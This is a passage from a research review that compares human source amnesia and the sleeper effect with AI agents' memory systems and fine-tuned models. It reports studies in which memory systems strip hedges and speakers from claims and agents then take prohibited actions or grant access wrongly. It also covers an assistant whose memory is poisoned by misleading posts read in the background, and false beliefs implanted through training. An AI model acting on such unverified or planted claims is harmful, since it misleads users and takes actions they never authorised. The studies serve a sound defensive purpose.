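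The study is small, however. The percentages for source questions are consistent with 62 questions per system, so one answer changes a score by 1.6 points, and the scores for A-MEM and the full conversation differ by one answer. The count of storage-side losses may also be too high, because Ding and Wu counted a source as lost when it was absent from the retrieved text. Some of those sources might have been in other records that the search didn't find. Even so, the gap between one or two losses and 20 is too large for a few misclassified answers to explain.

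### From a stored claim to an action

Losing a source matters most when an agent acts on the claim. Zhan and colleagues designed their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, to follow a claim from the conversation to the action. They started with 50 recorded customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telephone companies. They inserted a claim into each conversation in seven different ways, each of which could lead to a particular mistake. For example, a third party's report could be mistaken for a fact about the user, or the assistant's suggestion for the user's decision. This produced the 350 pairs described earlier, each of which matches a weakly sourced claim with a version the user states directly.

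Both twins end with the same request, which requires the agent to use the claim without repeating it. For instance, the agent might have to fill in the user's city by finding "Seattle" in its memory. It should go ahead if the user said it, but is prohibited from doing so if the claim came only from a third party. Since the claim, the request and the available tools are identical, any difference in the agent's behaviour must come from the source.

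When writing memories, the models kept 26.0% of the weakly sourced claims on average and stated about two-thirds of those too firmly. They kept 61.5% of the same claims when the user made them directly. So the source had some effect on what they stored, but they seldom recorded the source itself.

Some models looked safe mainly because they stored very little. GPT-5.5 stored only 5.2% of the weakly sourced claims too firmly, but it kept just 11.2% of them, so it stored nearly half of the kept claims too firmly. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 39.4% and stored 30.4% too firmly, or about three-quarters of those it kept. In a further test, Zhan and colleagues told the models which passage to remember, but not how far to trust it. The models then kept 83.5% of the weakly sourced claims, up from 25.3% with the same basic prompt, and the share they stored too firmly rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Improving a system's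 recall could therefore make its source errors more common. Prompts and labels that preserve the source reduce the problem.

Seven models received a stored claim with its source removed, followed by the request. They took the prohibited action in 50.3% of the weakly sourced cases and the permitted action in 49.4% of the matched cases. These rates are nearly equal because the models had no information to distinguish the two kinds of case. A more careful model could refuse more often, but it would also refuse more legitimate requests. Leaving the source in the wording of the memory reduced prohibited actions only to 40.5%, so the models often failed to act on a source even when they could read it.

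The 50.3% figure assumes that the claim has reached the agent's memory. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write the memories itself and then act on them, it kept the claim in only 139 of the 350 cases and took the prohibited action in 59 of the 350 (16.9%). The action is prohibited because the benchmark lets only the user authorise it, so a claim from another source can be true and still not justify it. For example, a calendar can show that the user is free on Tuesday afternoon, but not that they want a dentist appointment then.

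### Lessons that lose their conditions

Agents also store lessons from their own experience, such as a method that solved a problem. The most important context to keep is often when the lesson applies. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models can drop this context when they repeatedly rewrite lessons. In one test, which used simulated household chores, some tasks required the agent to put an object somewhere, and others required it to clean the object first. A lesson from the first kind of task, such as "take the object straight to the shelf", would be bad advice for the second. As the models distilled more lessons from one kind of task, the lessons increasingly interfered with the other.

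In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, which require inferring a rule from examples. They chose 19 puzzles that the model had solved without memory. They then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle.

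A drop from 100% can be misleading, because a model may have solved some of the puzzles the first time by luck. The successful single-update version is evidence against that explanation, and so is a larger test. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4's average accuracy was 55.1% after the first round of updates and 38.5% after the tenth. Luck in choosing the puzzles would have affected both figures alike.

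The researchers then changed what the model could do during an update, while keeping the experiences and their order the same:

| What the model could do when updating its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---:|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
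| Keep the original records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Much of the drop in performance came from rewriting lessons. The model also did worse when it saw old lessons, presumably because it carried their mistakes into new ones. But even a model that wrote each lesson afresh did worse than one with the original records, so it lost some useful information when it first turned an experience into a lesson.

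More capable agents had the same problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues let a coding agent freely inspect, revise and delete its own memories. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 78% of the puzzles without memory; when it used memory, it peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it solved 40% without memory, and its score with memory peaked at 58% and fell to 48%, so memory still helped at the end, but less than earlier.

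These experiments measured how many puzzles and tasks the agents solved, not whether the agents' lessons included their sources. Lost conditions explain only part of the decline, because the models also combined experiences that didn't belong together and learned rules too specific to the examples they had seen. The results do show that rewriting can make a memory worse even when everything that went into it was correct.

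### Amnesia and deletion

Source amnesia describes what goes wrong in an agent's memory better than it explains why. The students' memory of the source faded over a week, without anyone interfering with it. An agent's record doesn't change with time unless a model rewrites it. Rewriting may be closest to a person retelling a story, where details drop out a little at a time. But an agent can lose a source completely the first time it writes the memory.

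The source is also more readily available to the model than it was to the amnesic patients, who may have failed to bind the fact to the occasion or failed to retrieve the connection later. The model has the whole conversation in its context when it writes the memory, and the difference between 61.5% and 26.0% in AuthMem-Bench suggests that it responds to who made the claim. Yet the memory it writes doesn't mention the source.

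The errors differ too. Patients with source amnesia who had lost the source usually said they had guessed or worked out the answer, which would warn a listener to check it. The memory entry "The user lives in Seattle" carries no such warning and suggests that the user said so. This error is closer to naming the wrong experimenter than to source amnesia in the strict sense. Tests of agents could separate the two errors as Schacter and colleagues did, by allowing "unknown" as an answer and counting how often an agent gives it when the source is missing.

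The remedies differ for the same reason. A suggestion can restore memories after hypnosis, but it can't help an agent that has deleted the source. Keeping more of the original does help. Ding and Wu found the fewest storage-side losses in A-MEM and Cognee, the two systems that preserved most of the original context. The six systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that preserving context was the cause, but the puzzle experiments, which varied only the method of updating, also support that explanation.

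If a memory system keeps everything, its records grow without limit and become harder to search. The reader model still has to work out where each fact came from. In MEMPROBE, it got a third of the source questions wrong even when it had the full conversation.

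## Discounted claims that regain influence

The tabloid reader had a reason to ignore the story about the film star when she first saw it. If she forgets the reason sooner than the story, the story could persuade her more a month later than it did at the checkout. Psychologists call this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect. A discounting cue is whatever made the person doubt the message at first, such as an untrustworthy source or a retraction. Unlike source amnesia, which only requires someone to remember a fact and forget its origin, the sleeper effect requires them to come to believe it more, and psychologists argued for decades over whether that happens.

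### An effect that textbooks accepted too early

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) traces the idea of a sleeper effect to the Second World War, when the psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues studied how a propaganda film affected American soldiers. They compared soldiers who had seen the film with soldiers who hadn't, some after five days and others after nine weeks. The two groups' opinions differed more after nine weeks. One explanation the researchers offered was that people forget the source of information sooner than the information.

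In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss tested this explanation. Participants read articles on four topics, with the source printed on the same page. For instance, an article in favour of selling antihistamines without a prescription came from either a medical journal or a mass-market picture magazine. Expert sources changed more people's minds at first, but four weeks later the source no longer mattered. Macmillan's textbook figure *The Sleeper Effect* shows this result, which made the study famous.

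A gap like this can close in two ways. Suppose people rate their agreement from 0 to 10, and the journal's readers start at 8 while the magazine's readers start at 5. If both groups end at 6, the magazine's readers have become more persuaded, which psychologists call an absolute sleeper effect. If both end at 5, the gap has closed only because the journal's readers now agree less. This is a relative sleeper effect, which ordinary forgetting can explain.

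Hovland and Weiss's data are consistent with both possibilities. For the less credible sources, Kumkale and Albarracín calculated rises of 0.13, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.32 standard deviations on the four topics, but the 95% confidence interval for each rise includes zero.

Most participants could also still name the source after the delay, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that the link between source and message weakens, an explanation known as dissociation. The magazine's readers could still say where they had read about antihistamines, but they no longer thought of the magazine when they thought about the drug.

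Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, found that about 75% of the recent social psychology textbooks on their shelves treated the sleeper effect as established. They had only wanted to use the effect to study something else. When it didn't appear, they kept trying, and eventually ran seven versions of the experiment with a total of 656 participants.

Participants watched videotaped arguments about health, such as a case against annual check-ups. In the first versions of the experiment, some learned that the argument came from a leading medical researcher, and others that it came from a "nature therapist" who distrusted modern medicine. In later versions, the experimenters instead warned participants that the content wasn't necessarily factual. Participants gave their opinions on a 15-point scale soon afterwards and again about two weeks later.

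Opinions hardly changed among participants who had reason to doubt the message, although the experiments were large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a true rise of half a point. The credible source lost influence over the two weeks, at least among participants who hadn't heard counterarguments beforehand. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed, as it usually does, without any rise among the doubters.

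One version did seem to produce a rise in agreement. Participants who heard its argument for large doses of vitamin C at first agreed with that position less than people who had never heard the argument. Two weeks later, their agreement had partly recovered. Without the comparison group, this recovery would have looked like a sleeper effect.

Gillig and Greenwald then reread the earlier laboratory studies and found that none had reported a statistically significant rise. Researchers had gradually started to count a narrowing gap as a sleeper effect. Gillig and Greenwald concluded that they did not know where, if anywhere, the effect occurs.

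### The conditions that produce a rise

Charles Gruder and colleagues found the sleeper effect in 1978, using a procedure that differed from earlier ones in several ways. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues then ran 17 experiments to find out which differences mattered (*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, 1988).

In the first 16 experiments, participants read many short messages on a computer in a single session. Some messages, for example, praised an invented brand and came either from the magazine *Consumer Reports* or from the manufacturer. In the first four experiments, the team named the source before the message and found no rise. When the team named the source afterwards, rises appeared, though not reliably. Five of the 26 tests in these experiments were statistically significant, and in four of those five the discounting cue came after the message.

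Timing alone wasn't enough, so the team added two more steps from Gruder's procedure. Participants had to pick out the message's important arguments while reading and rate the source's trustworthiness right after the cue, before giving their own opinion.

The last experiment repeated Gruder's study with 400 students. They read an article against the four-day working week and underlined the main point of each paragraph. The magazine's editor then told them in a note that new research had shown that the article's conclusion was false. Six weeks later, interviewers reached 294 of the students by telephone for a survey that seemed unrelated.

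Immediately after reading the note, students were about as opposed to the four-day week as a comparison group who had read about something else, so the note had cancelled the article's effect. Six weeks later, their opposition had risen by 0.30 standard deviations, a significant increase. Opposition did not rise among students who had read the note before the article. At six weeks, only 8.4% of students could state the note's content.

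This is a true absolute rise, but it rests on one article. Gruder's group had failed to get the effect with a different article, about turning right at a red light. Adjusting a procedure until it works is also risky, and *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986), by the same four psychologists, had used the history of the sleeper effect as an example of researchers doing this. The four psychologists' own 17 experiments invite the same suspicion, although the last one largely followed a procedure that another group had already published.

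### Two rates of decay

Pratkanis and colleagues doubted that dissociation could explain their results. If the link between a message and its cue simply weakens over time, it shouldn't matter which came first. They proposed instead that the message and the cue push opinion in opposite directions. Under their explanation, called differential decay, a cue that comes last has a strong effect at first, but that effect fades faster than the message's.

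The order of message and cue doesn't show why a discount fades, because a cue that comes last might also form a weaker link with the message. Kumkale and Albarracín note that researchers can't conclusively tell whether information is lost from memory or only hard to retrieve. The difference matters in practice because a reminder can restore a discount that people have only stopped thinking about.

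A small model shows how differential decay can produce a rise even though nothing in memory grows stronger. Let a claim's influence after *t* weeks be

*I*(*t*) = 10e^(−0.05*t*) − 8e^(−0.5*t*).

The first term is the effect of the message and the second is the effect of the cue. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. The message loses half its strength in about 14 weeks, while the cue loses half in about 10 days.

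| Weeks | Effect of the message | Effect of the cue | Influence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 |

Influence more than triples in four weeks, peaks shortly afterwards, and then declines as the message itself fades. It never exceeds the influence the same message would have without a cue, which is given by the first term alone.

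The model also explains why so many studies found only a narrowing gap between the message with the cue and the message without it. That gap is the second term, the cue's remaining strength, which shrinks whether influence rises or falls. Influence rises at the start only if the cue loses more points per week than the message does. Here the cue initially loses 8 × 0.5 = 4 points a week and the message loses 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the cue had started at 0.8 instead of 8, it would initially have lost only 0.4 points a week. Influence would then have fallen from 9.2 to 8.1 over four weeks, while the gap narrowed from 0.8 to 0.1.

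### The combined evidence

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. When a message came with a discounting cue, persuasion rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. But people who had received no message also changed by 0.08, so the average is not evidence of an absolute sleeper effect. Persuasion from credible sources fell by 0.21, which produced the familiar narrowing of the gap between credible and discounted messages.

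The average combines conditions with different results. When the cue came last and participants had good reason or opportunity to think about the message, such as when it concerned them directly or they read it more than once, the rise was about 0.25 standard deviations. This was significantly more than the change among people who had received no message, and would move the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. When the cue came first, there was no reliable rise under any of these conditions.

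Two other results fit the model. In 26 data sets, the rise was larger where the cue had initially cancelled more of the message's effect. Chance may account for part of this, since a first measurement that happens to be low makes both the cue's effect and the later rise look larger. In the 11 data sets with information on whether people remembered the cue, the rise was larger where fewer did.

Persuasion also rose more when the cue was a disclaimer, such as the editor's note (0.22 standard deviations), than when it was an untrustworthy source (0.02). Disclaimers always came after the message, which explains part of the difference. When the untrustworthy source was also identified after the message, the rise was still only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero.

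The evidence is therefore weakest for cases like the tabloid reader's, where the only reason for doubt is a poor source she knew about from the start. She would be more likely to show a sleeper effect if she had read the story with interest and then seen a retraction. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same reasoning to "disputed" labels on false news stories, since a label's benefit may fade while the story stays in memory.

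### Losing the cue in one step

An agent's stored text doesn't fade, so an agent can't show differential decay the way people do. But a model that rewrites "Rumour has it that Alice is an admin" as "Alice's clearance is admin" deletes the cue that the claim is a rumour. In the illustrative model, the claim's influence immediately jumps from 2 to 10, which is higher than it could ever reach in the human case. It stays there until something changes the record.

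Kwon tested how consistently memory systems do this by comparing mem0 with LangMem, another product that turns conversations into stored facts, and with a store that keeps every turn word for word. In every test, the two products stored a passing remark about Alice's promotion as fact, and the word-for-word store never did. In one test, the remark came in a chatty message that began by mentioning a broken coffee machine, and mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

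These perfect scores overstate the contrast. Kwon counted a remark as flattened if the stored version no longer showed who said it. The word-for-word store labels each turn with its speaker, so it was bound to pass. Kwon also describes the remarks as hedged, but they were only casual, and none of the five wordings contained a word like "probably". The tests therefore show that the products dropped the speaker, but are weaker evidence about whether they drop expressions of doubt.

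In a smaller test with real hedges, Kwon gave claims about 12 people to Zep, a system that stores facts as a network. Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a plain fact, but it recorded rumours that way in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the speaker from attributed claims in all 12. It also kept the original remarks, so a reader that checked them could still find the doubt. How much doubt survives evidently depends on how someone expresses it and which system stores it.

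### Which words hold an agent back

Deleting a cue can increase a claim's influence only if the cue was reducing it. To find out which cues reduce a claim's influence, Kwon skipped the memory system and put seven versions of the false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five language models. Each model decided on 72 requests for access. The table shows the share of requests that a model wrongly granted.

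| Stored wording | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "A user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Falsely credited to the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
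| "A user thinks" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every model that took the claim at face value made the same decisions, so the figure 0.81, which depends on the mix of requests, recurs. Naming a user as the source made a clear difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Hedges stopped most wrongful grants, and the two Claude models made almost no wrongful grants when they saw a hedge.

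A general readiness to grant access doesn't explain these results. In a further test, Alice was an admin, but the memory falsely described her as a viewer. All three models tested wrongly refused her requests when the claim was unhedged, and two of them stopped doing so when it was hedged.

Some hedges had little effect. Four of the five models granted access as often for "Alice is reportedly an admin" as for the flat statement. In 18 of the 19 grants by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Kwon examined, the model's explanation mentioned that the claim was unverified or came only from memory. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned the doubt. GPT-5.4, a more capable model that Kwon tested separately, granted only 5% of requests on average when the claim was hearsay.

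Hedges also worked less well in a second task, in which the models approved expenses against a remembered budget that was too high. Adding "probably" barely reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrongful approvals, from 0.38 to 0.33, and didn't reduce GPT-4o mini's at all. Naming the source again made no difference.

For these models, losing the record that a user made a claim would usually change little, because that attribution hadn't made them cautious. Losing "rumor has it" would matter far more, since the phrase accounts for the difference between 0.00 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human results were similar, with disclaimers producing a larger rebound than poor sources, but the resemblance may be superficial. People did discount untrustworthy sources at first, whereas "a user states" gives a model no particular reason for distrust. Kwon didn't test a named source with a record of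 being wrong.

Kwon also compares two wordings rather than following one memory as it changes. The closest Kwon comes to a before-and-after comparison is the test of the three memory stores, in which mem0's rewriting increased the claim's influence on only one of five models. Given the records mem0 had rewritten, all five models wrongly granted 72% of requests. Given the original remark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted none, but the other four still granted 72%.

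### A correction that never arrived

A memory can also mislead when it was once true but no longer is. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentioned early on that Alice had become an admin, before the conversation moved on. In half of them, someone later said that she had lost the role. mem0 and LangMem both recorded the correction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which decided whether to grant requests, wrongly granted none of 16.

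In the other half, Alice lost the role outside the conversation, and the memory system never received that information. In those cases, 11 of 16 requests (0.69) were wrongly granted with mem0's records and 12 of 16 (0.75) with LangMem's.

Kwon treats this as the same failure as the flattened remark, but in the sleeper effect someone receives a discounting cue and then loses it, whereas here the cue never arrived. Kwon didn't run this test with the word-for-word store, so the results don't show that rewriting caused the errors, and an exact copy of the conversation would also have been out of date.

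Keeping the date would help more. In Kwon's examples, mem0 recorded an approximate date for Alice's promotion, so a careful reader could ask whether the record was still current. LangMem recorded that she was promoted "last week", which a reader can't date without knowing when LangMem wrote it.

Kwon worked alone and built all the scenarios by hand. Three of the five main models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh hedges better, as GPT-5.4 did. The models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so the rates describe these scenarios and don't estimate how often agents would make the same mistakes in everyday use.

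### What an agent reads in the background

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention the sleeper effect by name in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*. They studied OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs at intervals to check sources such as email and news feeds. In the January 2026 version they tested, whatever it read there entered the same session as its conversation with the user, who usually didn't see that material.

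On a private copy of a social network for AI agents, the researchers exposed the assistant to misleading posts about software versions, financial products and academic papers. The assistant then did unrelated tasks, and the user asked it, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned. In a new session, the user asked a question to which the misleading content was relevant.

| User's request to save | Misleading content saved | Misled in the new session |
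|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% |
| Request to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% |

Web search reduced the last figure to 42.2%. When the misleading post appeared among 19 harmless ones, the assistant saved its content in 28.9% of cases after the firmest request and was misled in 17.8%. All the assistants used Claude Haiku 4.5. The same model judged whether they had been misled, though the researchers checked a sample by hand.

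One comparison looks like a delayed rise. When the user asked the question immediately in the same session, the assistant was misled in about 47% of cases, averaged over its five assigned personalities. In a new session after the firmest request to save, it was misled in 75.6%. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

But the request used the words "useful findings", which may have led the assistant to treat the post as a useful finding. After the direct instruction, which didn't use those words, the figure was 42.2%, slightly below the immediate figure. The posts also had signs of credibility, including a moderator's name and approving comments, and no discounting cue that could be lost, so even a real rise would not have been a sleeper effect. The study is better evidence that content a user never saw can enter an agent's memory and influence its later answers.

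### Fading compared with rewriting

People and agents are most alike in that both can retain a claim after losing the reason to doubt it, and the claim can then influence them more than it did before. People lose that reason gradually, as in source amnesia, while an agent loses it when a model rewrites the record.

The order of events also seems to affect people and AI memory systems differently. People are most likely to show a sleeper effect when the correction comes after a message has already persuaded them. mem0 and LangMem handled that order well when the message and correction were in the same conversation, because they wrote the correction into the record. Kwon didn't test whether the correction would survive further rewriting.

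Neither Kwon nor Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed a discounted claim through successive rewrites to see whether its influence grew. Gillig and Greenwald's experience suggests testing this by giving one agent a claim with a reason to doubt it, a second agent the claim alone, and a third no claim. All three would make the same decision before the first rewrite and after each one. In a true sleeper effect, the first agent's decisions would shift toward the claim by more than any shift in the third's. If the first two agents became more alike only because the second began to lose the claim, the effect would be relative.

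They could also read the first agent's record after every rewrite to see whether the claim gained influence when the doubt disappeared from the text.

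## Claims learned in training without their warnings

The agent errors described so far happened in stored text. Engineers can also consolidate an agent's history into the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on that history.

During training, a model predicts each next word of a document, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual words more probable. Training on "Rumour has it that Alice is an admin" makes that sentence more probable but creates no separate record of its source. An engineer must question the model or analyse its internal activity to find out whether it has kept the source.

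### Training on documents with warnings

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning survives this process. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true. They then added several sentences at the start and end of each document to warn that the story was fabricated.

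The researchers trained a separate copy of the language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim, including some designed to detect whether it was only repeating the documents. The belief rate is the share of answers in which the model treated the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt only | 15.3% |
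| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |

The warnings lowered the belief rate after training by only 3.8 percentage points. The result was similar when a warning came immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Yet the model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt.

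The team tried other labels, such as marking the claims as fiction or giving them a 3% probability of being true, but these worked no better. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the belief rate rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every kind of label they tested.

### Why "did not win" works

The belief rate fell to 39.9% when the documents also named the real winner, Noah Lyles, or gave the equivalent correction for the other claims. When new documents instead denied the claim within the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the belief rates for the two claims tested were 0% and 7%.

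The 7% figure is for Brennan Holloway, an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist when asked an open question, but sometimes wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. Training had taught the model the denial but had also linked his name to the profession.

The way training works suggests why the position of the denial matters. Let *w* be a warning and *c* the text after it that presents the claim as true. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for this document is

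−log P(*w*) − log P(*c* | *w*).

The second term rewards the model for making the claim more probable after a warning. The formula doesn't determine how the model should answer a later question about the Olympics that contains no warning. Training might make the claim more probable only after warnings, or it might do so everywhere. When the denial is part of the claim itself, as in "did not win", the model learns to write "not" between Sheeran's name and the verb.

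Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn such documents without accepting the claim. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents about an invented 2015 eruption of Vesuvius, with repeated warnings that the claim was false, and added 150 questions with answers that didn't endorse it. The model predicted similar new documents as well as a model trained without those answers (loss was 1.12 for both), but it could still treat the eruption as false. When the team removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose. Training on these documents therefore tends to produce the false belief but doesn't have to, and the team doesn't yet know where this tendency comes from.

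### Plausible claims and credible sources

In an earlier study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents supporting false facts of varying plausibility. Some documents began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones, such as a made-up story about a golfer's career. When asked, the model easily recognised that documents with the notice were untrustworthy.

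The Sheeran claim is egregious too, yet warnings gave little protection on average in the later study. The two teams used different models, and Mayne and colleagues had changed how they generated documents so that models would learn the claims better. They also found the strongest effect for plausible claims, so a model's existing knowledge seems to protect it more than a warning does. An agent's memories of its users lack that protection, because nothing in a model's general knowledge contradicts a claim such as "Alice is an admin".

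Slocum and colleagues also tested documents that featured well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all, and this made no difference to belief. By contrast, Hovland and Weiss's readers were at first less persuaded by a picture magazine than by a medical journal. The comparison is imperfect because none of Slocum and colleagues' sources was openly disreputable. Replacing technical language in the documents with everyday wording lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

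One procedure did prevent the model from acquiring the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained it on chats in which the instructions stated the false facts and told it to pretend they were true. Without those instructions, the trained model no longer accepted the facts. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

A simpler possibility is that the model could take the facts from the instructions, so it had less need to store them in its parameters. In a short additional test, Mayne and colleagues put a description of the claim in the user's message and didn't train the model to predict it. The model then didn't come to believe the claim at all, although its training responses still contained the full documents.

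### Teaching a model to cite its training

Models can learn where a fact came from if their training requires it. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 documents about fictitious people, with a separate identifier for each document. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

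When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. When the identifier appeared only once per document, the model was poor at naming the source unless it first recited the rest of the document. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that a single identifier becomes linked to the document as a whole, while a question concerns one fact.

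Repeating the identifier helped much less with real documents, whose facts are harder to isolate. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore generated extra training examples that restated facts in different ways. The model had to give facts from a named document in some examples and cite the documents for given facts in others. The table shows results for questions about scientific papers, with document titles as identifiers.

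| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Answer score (out of 100) | Citations that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training on the documents | 65.9 | 0.6% |
| Title after each passage | 65.7 | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 62.4 | 2.5% |
| Extra examples linking facts and titles | 66.6 | 32.6% |

The extra examples greatly improved source memory but hardly changed item memory. They contained about seven times as much text as the original documents, and two-thirds of the citations were still wrong.

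Another of their tests helps to distinguish a missing source from one that the model can't retrieve. After many passes over the documents, a model could name a document's title in 74.6% of cases when given the full text, but in only 6.0% when given just a question and its own answer. The model had learned the titles but rarely retrieved the right one from a question about a single fact, which is closer to a read-out failure than to storage-side loss. With the extra examples, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

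### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also learn to believe some sources more than others without being able to name them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with made-up names for famous people. A training document might say that "xyz" means Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two random strings of letters, each standing for a different source.

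In the first stage, the model also trained on questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always agreed with one source's definitions and contradicted the other's. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions from both sources, with no questions and answers to show which were right. It still absorbed more from the source that had been reliable in the first stage.

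The effect was small, and in one test the model answered questions better about names defined with a third string it had never seen before than about names defined with the reliable source's string. But the main result shows that a source can affect how much a model learns from a document, which the experiments with warnings might seem to rule out.

However, the model apparently kept no usable record of the source. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from the model's internal activity, which string had accompanied a definition. The classifiers failed when the string came first, as in the main experiment, but succeeded when it came between the made-up name and the real one. So in the main experiment, the model seems to have weighted the two sources differently during learning without retaining which source each definition came from.

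The first stage gave the model evidence about which source to trust. A model may need similar evidence about a warning label before the label affects what it learns, but a small attempt by Mayne and colleagues to teach models what the warnings meant had mixed or negative results. Ordinary training may provide little evidence about which sources to trust. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, notes that models often don't see several documents on the same subject together during training. It suggests adding information such as web addresses to training documents, which researchers have so far tried only in small models.

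### From answers to decisions

A high belief rate doesn't show how much a false claim will influence a model's behavior. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cities. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements, partly because the selection rule could correct some wrong answers. But the game's overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because conflicting answers could also lead the rule to pick a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. Later training on the true facts corrected the models' direct answers but did not fully repair the choice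 of city.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced some kind of legal action, and only 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some accounts repeated the arson story without the false number, so checking only for the number would miss them.

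### Failed binding or delayed influence

The finding in *Negation Neglect* resembles the sleeper effect in that a claim gains influence despite a reason to doubt it. But the trained models already accepted the claims at the end of training, so there was no initial doubt to fade.

The Vesuvius experiment came closest to showing a delayed rise in belief, since the model first treated the claim as false and later accepted it. But in a sleeper effect, belief rises without any new exposure to the claim, and here the later training kept presenting it.

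A model that repeats a claim without its warning resembles a person who never linked a fact to its context. The model may well learn the warning, since training also rewards it for predicting those words, but a question about the claim doesn't bring up the warning. In early, informal tests, Mayne and colleagues saw models repeat the conclusions of retracted scientific papers, even though the models correctly reported the retractions when asked about the papers themselves. The training data may also have included copies of the papers without retraction notices, so these cases don't prove that the models failed to link the claims to their warnings.

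Reminders are less useful when a model has no link between a claim and its warning. Slocum and colleagues told trained models that they had just learned something false and should rely on common sense. This only slightly lowered the models' belief in the false claims, except for some of the most implausible ones. A more specific reminder might work better, because this one didn't identify the false claim.

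A true sleeper effect might still occur in a model's parameters if a denial faded sooner than the claim it denied. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) gives some reason to test for this. It describes a small model that learned twenty facts one after another. In 54 cases, the model could no longer answer any test question about a fact, but the statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of its original increase in probability. Some trace of a claim can therefore persist after a model stops using it in answers. Researchers could teach a model that Holloway is not a dentist, train it on unrelated material, and see whether it begins to call him one.

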